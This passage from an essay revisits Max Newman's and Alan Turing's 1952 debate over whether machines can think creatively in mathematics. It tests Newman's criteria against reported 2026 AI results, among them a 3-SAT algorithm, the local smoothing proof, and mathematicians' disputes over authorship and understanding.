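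In public Newman was much more guarded. His letter to *The Times*, printed on 14 June, was sober. In a note that the *British Medical Journal* printed on 25 June, the day after his wife wrote her letter, he emphasised the machine's uses in mathematics. He wrote that it could play "a legally correct game of bridge, poker, or chess", meaning only that it would follow the rules. He also suggested that people were paying too much attention to whether machines could do everything that counts as thinking. The journal's editorial quoted his phrase about games, then called it "merely bad logic" to infer that machines would one day fall in love or write sonnets.

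Irvine's account is second-hand, and the plan to teach a machine to see a joke may not have been entirely serious. The wager suggests that Newman did not expect much of its chess. Even so, he seems to have been more hopeful than his public statements showed, and his "some reserve" of 1951 probably expressed that hope cautiously.

### Who gets the credit in 2026?

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. In a network where every link has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Their algorithm finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that earlier methods had come very close to this,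 and that a method using random choices had achieved it, but that the problem had been open for decades. Aaronson's wife had spent roughly two years on it. Khanna and his colleagues wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", naming the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the work, simplified it and made it clearer.

This is hard to reconcile with the dictum as Hartree understood it. Nobody knew how to order a machine to produce the algorithm, and nobody had written out a search that was bound to find it, as Newman had for his chess problem. A defender of Lovelace could say that the model's ideas ultimately belonged to the people whose mathematics it had learnt from, but Khanna, Putterman and Song had also learnt from earlier mathematicians, and nobody takes that as proof that people cannot have ideas. Jefferson had asked who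 was learning, and in this case Khanna, Putterman and Song certainly were.

A reader who sees the result only in a list of references will not learn any of this. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cites it under the names of the three humans only. The acknowledgements of *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describe a similar division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is, and the human authors simplified both, wrote the paper and took full responsibility for it.

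Such statements became common within months. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had been 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, as Quanta Magazine reported that month in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

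Quanta also described a dispute over whose name should go on the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Anthropic's practice fits Turing's view that a machine can originate something. OpenAI's practice credits the people who built the machine, much as Hartree credited the programmer. But Hartree's programmer had thought out every instruction, whereas nobody at OpenAI had thought out the proofs.

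Mathematicians could accept that a model had an idea and still refuse to call it an author, because an author also has to answer for mistakes. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) includes this responsibility in the human contribution, along with choosing the problem and creating concepts. He would give a person no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. Someone who had an idea unaided could therefore get no credit for it, so the rule measures what people can still add and does not settle who originated an idea.

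Some mathematicians fear that AI companies will get the credit for human work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in October that when students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI, several thousand people signed a letter warning that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to care less about ownership and priority, and universities to judge them less by their papers alone and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. Turing had recommended oral examination in 1950 as a way to find out whether a machine understood its own sonnet.

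## Could a machine do creative mathematics?

Newman had been thinking about this question since at least the Manchester philosophy seminar of October 1949. There he answered Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who had evidently argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's limits what machines can do. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statement about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. His proof shows how to construct such a statement, and anyone who trusts the rules can see that the statement is true.

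A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules therefore seems to miss something a person can see. The notes of the meeting, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others, record Newman's reply. He said Gödel's recipe is itself a definite rule, so a machine can follow it and produce the statements too. He might have added that a person can be sure of such a statement only if they are sure the rules are consistent, and people often aren't sure of that when the system is complicated.

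Newman did not think logic could settle whether minds differ from machines. He thought the claim that they do had to rest on a belief that machines cannot do anything "radically new", and he wanted people to investigate that belief by experiment. He found it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to need "an original set of syntheses". In that paper Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about whole numbers. Constructing the unprovable statement is fairly mechanical once you have this numbering, but nobody had a rule for coming up with the numbering itself.

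Polanyi still held that a machine, unlike a mind, can be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He also described a machine that, when it reaches a contradiction, goes back to look at the steps that led there. Jefferson asked whether human beings did this kind of thing. Turing said, "Yes – mathematicians," and the notes record a murmur of "are mathematicians human beings?"

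Newman's experiment would be hard to run today as he described it, because language models have been trained on many explanations of Gödel's proof. A fair version needs a problem whose solution nobody has written down.

### Framing a concept

In the 1952 broadcast Newman described two kinds of mathematical invention: framing a new concept and finding a new method for a problem. He thought framing a concept was much harder, and gave the concept of number as an example. The integers, the real numbers used to compare lengths and the complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, have nothing obvious in common. Greek mathematicians had separate words for the integers and the real numbers, and no single idea that covered both. Newman said mathematicians had only recently abstracted a general notion of kinds of number and defined it accurately.

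Newman mentioned the number-field, a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The real numbers form a field and so do the complex numbers, but the integers don't, because 1 divided by 2 is not an integer. Somebody had to decide that this distinction was worth making. Newman argued that sorting things by a property already specified is not enough, since the concept itself "has to be framed". He asked whether anyone could even guess how a machine might frame a concept that its programmer did not have either.

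Turing thought trying out possibilities would work here too. Whatever concepts are, he said, they have an outward form in words and combinations of words. A machine could make up these combinations more or less at random and "give them marks for various merits". Newman asked whether that would take too long. Turing agreed it would be "shockingly slow", but said the machine could start on something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet under the word "precipitation". It might manage harder things later, he said, if it kept improving its methods.

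A simple calculation supports Newman. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives $10^{15}$ five-word sequences. At 300 a second, about its rate for single multiplications, the Manchester machine would have needed about 100,000 years to form and mark them all. Marking is a bigger problem than speed, though. Turing said he would not like to have to give rules for rating a concept's usefulness, but his machine needs such rules to distinguish a useful concept like "precipitation" from an arbitrary one that covers rain, hail and Tuesdays. Copeland calls the suggestion an economical illustration of how a machine might acquire new concepts for itself, which is fair as long as someone can supply the marks.

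Braithwaite raised a different objection, that a machine cannot recognise similarities unless its programme specifies which ones to expect. He saw little difficulty in analogies that someone can state exactly, because an engineer can design a machine to recognise a given mathematical structure. His objection concerned vague analogies, where a person feels that two cases are alike but doesn't know in what respect.

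Turing answered with an account of how analogy might work in the brain. Suppose someone is trying to explain to him that a thing that is not not green must be green, and he can't follow until the other man compares it to crossing the road twice, which brings you back to where you started. Turing guessed that the brain saves parts by using some of the same connections for both ideas. Talk of "dreary nots and not-nots" fails to reach the right part of the brain, but the comparison with the road reaches it by another route. If analogy had a purely mechanical explanation like this, he said, a digital computer could do the same. Jefferson said there was no such explanation in terms of cells and fibres, and Turing admitted he had left a great deal to the imagination.

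Turing's account suggests how a system could respond to a likeness that nobody had listed for it, and Braithwaite was wrong to rule this out. Programs that learn from examples now routinely respond to such likenesses. But in Turing's story, someone else thinks of the road analogy. The shared connections explain why the analogy works once someone has offered it, but not how anyone comes up with a good one, which was what Newman had asked.

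### The time argument

Newman returned to the question of time later in the broadcast. He said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester machine find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. He argued that a solution has to come within a reasonable time. He did not expect better hardware to help much, because he thought it "most unlikely" that engineers could ever make machines more than a thousand or two times faster.

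This forecast was badly wrong. A machine one or two thousand times faster would have done between 300,000 and 600,000 multiplications a second, and an ordinary laptop now does billions. The largest supercomputers passed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second in 2022, roughly $3 \times 10^{15}$ times the Manchester machine's rate. Much of that gain comes from using many processors at once, but on Newman's figures, a job that would have taken five billion years in 1952 would now take less than a minute. The runs "done in a flash" that he had dismissed became possible within 70 years.

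Exhaustive chess did not become possible, because the game is also larger than Newman had thought. The American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about $10^{43}$ positions. A machine that examined $10^{18}$ of them every second would still need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years. Chess programs overtook the best human players by examining a tiny selection of the possible lines and judging the positions they reached. Newman was right that a better method can matter more than a faster machine, although he underestimated how fast machines would become by a factor of more than a million million.

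Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in the time needed, but he was more optimistic. He said people might think it hopeless to try with a machine if they did not already know that brains could do these things in a reasonable time. Since brains can do them, he thought the difficulties might be smaller than they looked.

### Newman's test

Newman said most of the discussion had been about what a machine must do before people agree that it does everything they call thinking. He also asked where "the doubtful territory" begins, and answered that it begins with mathematical problems "for which no method is known". He suggested that existing machines might not be able to find new methods for these "in the way that men do".

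Newman said that a mathematician thinks about a problem for a few seconds or a few years, trying every analogy with problems already solved, and then has an idea. The mathematician works it out in detail and, if it is no good, waits for another. Newman's chess-problem routine also tried one thing after another, but it picked its moves at random, whereas a moderately good mathematician's ideas are "pre-selected", so that one of them has an appreciable chance of succeeding after a few trials. Newman quoted the sculptor Henry Moore, who said of his studies that "inexplicable jumps occur" when the work is more than an exercise. Newman believed that if a machine could imitate this "sudden pounce on an idea", everyone would agree that it had begun to think.

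Copeland, who named the proposal Newman's test, summarises it as solving a problem "for which no effective method exists", which is a different condition from Newman's. An effective method is a step-by-step procedure that always reaches the right answer in a finite time, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no such method exists for deciding whether any given formula of logic is valid. If a machine had to settle every case of a problem like that, no machine could pass. If a few cases were enough, a dull programme that lists proofs would pass easily. Newman's wording avoids both difficulties because it depends on what people have discovered so far, although a problem that tests a machine one year may be routine the next.

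The words "in the way that men do" are harder to apply. Newman had pointed out earlier in the discussion that Turing's test does not let anyone "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and that a judge must accept correct answers found reasonably quickly. But applying his own proposal seems to require looking behind the scenes, because it distinguishes a mathematician's pounce from a long run of random guesses that happens to succeed.

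### Jefferson on the pounce

Jefferson did not dispute the test. He said that physiologists were "particularly ignorant" of the physiology of the sudden inspiration Newman had described. Surgeons could stimulate a patient's exposed brain with electricity but could not produce ideas that way, though he thought it would have been really exciting if they could. The electroencephalograph, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, could not reveal what a man was thinking about. It could at least detect that something had begun, since Jefferson had remarked at the 1949 seminar that the trace stops when a man has to multiply 13 by 17. He said physiologists could follow a page of print only part of the way into the brain.

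This honest report weakened his case, because if nobody knew how a brain has an idea, nobody could say that a machine lacked what was needed. Jefferson may have seen this, because he then asked Newman whether machines with different anatomies could do the same work. Newman said that their logical plans were rather similar but their anatomy varied a lot. That answer prompted Jefferson to concede that a machine's results could count as thought. He said that a machine's value lay in its performance and speed, and that it could do things that would take a man thousands of lifetimes. He still gave man the credit for the ideas, adding "or so I think". Then he told Turing that it would be fun some day to hear two machines discuss "why human beings think that they think".

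Jefferson conceded this but still held that only people could have ideas, so his position differed only slightly from Newman's. A machine that found a new method would be producing an idea, which Jefferson thought only people could do.

### New methods in 2026

A problem in logic called 3-SAT is a clear case for the test. Given a list of conditions, each joining three true-or-false statements or their negations with "or", the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ assignments to try, which is more than $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100. Doubling a computer's speed allows for only one more statement. Researchers had found better methods than trying every assignment, but the time these took still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case would always grow exponentially, as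 Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. The "$o(n)$" means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, so the average factor by which each extra statement multiplies the running time approaches 1. The algorithm makes no random choices, and it also counts how many assignments work, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, confirms the result. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time.

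This meets Newman's condition that no method is known. It would fail Copeland's version, because 3-SAT has always had an effective method, which is to try every possible assignment. The new algorithm may not be fast in practice, since a method can be faster on enormous problems and still be useless on those anyone wants to solve. But the mathematical problem was whether such a method exists, and the model solved it in a reasonable time.

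The model wrote 14 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in doing so, or perhaps ten million words. That is a lot by human standards, but almost nothing compared with the number of texts a model could write by chance. Blind search of the kind Turing proposed for concepts could not have succeeded, so the model's ideas must have been pre-selected in Newman's sense. The model also seems to have looked widely, since the 92 references in the bibliography include several on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, as well as the expected works on satisfiability.

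OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, also from October, is a second case. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it is that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Newman had this kind of step in mind, inventing a second equation to study the first, when he spoke of new methods.

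### Luck and judgement

In August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of language models' most famous solutions by then were counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim. He tentatively suggested that because models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, they do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one happens to work. He thought people were better "for the moment" at surprising, conceptual arguments. He reported that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then decided that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found the same approach quite easily.

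He expected his remarks to date quickly, and part of the pattern he described did. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 of them, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. The rest mostly prove or disprove general statements. Readers cannot tell from the results alone how much luck went into them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the solutions. Anyone applying Newman's phrase "in the way that men do" also needs to know about the failed ideas.

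Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) does describe a failure. A staff member challenged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then still open. Claude did not prove it, but during the attempt it unexpectedly raised the known minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. People have also found smaller results while attempting famous problems. Even a full count of a model's failed ideas would be hard to judge against human work, because mathematicians seldom count the ideas they discard.

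The fact that the ideas had precedents is not a strong objection either. Gowers observed in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that plenty of perfectly good human mathematics also consists of combining existing knowledge and techniques. The mathematician Newman described spends years trying analogies with solved problems. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on an open problem for several weeks when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it, and Willison (2026) quotes him as welcoming an advance in "creative problem solving". On the available evidence, machines have passed Newman's test as he worded it, unless "in the way that men do" means taking as many wrong turnings as a human would.

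### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians accept the results but object to what companies are doing with them. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous solution used to be a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will damage this process. They wrote that "AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

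According to this sentence, AI conceives ideas, which Jefferson had denied machines could do. The sentence also exposes Newman's assumption that a new method comes with a person who understands it and can explain it to others. He used a new method as evidence of thought, and in 1952 the assumption was nearly always true. The 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI asked three specialists to lead in checking and explaining the 3-SAT result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to formulate the hypothesis that the model refuted.

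Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered the medallists in one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. This is a fair reply to the demand that a single reader grasp a whole proof. It is a weaker reply when nobody has absorbed the proof yet, although people can still study it, as they are doing with the algorithm for 3-SAT.

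### Has a machine framed a new concept?

There is much less evidence on Newman's harder task. The 3-SAT algorithm, the proof of local smoothing and OpenAI's 372 results all answer questions that people had posed in terms that people had defined. The auxiliary equation comes closest to a new concept, and it will become one in Newman's sense if mathematicians start using it on problems it wasn't designed for. That usually takes years, so results from October could hardly have passed that test by December.

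The two tasks may also be less separate than Newman thought. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis calls the proof of his own second-best theorem "shockingly easy", a few pages of ordinary group theory once the preliminaries are right. Most of the work had gone into finding the right definitions. Gödel's numbering of formulas was both a new concept and the method of his proof. A machine that keeps finding new methods may therefore already be making concepts that have gone unnoticed because few people have read its proofs closely.
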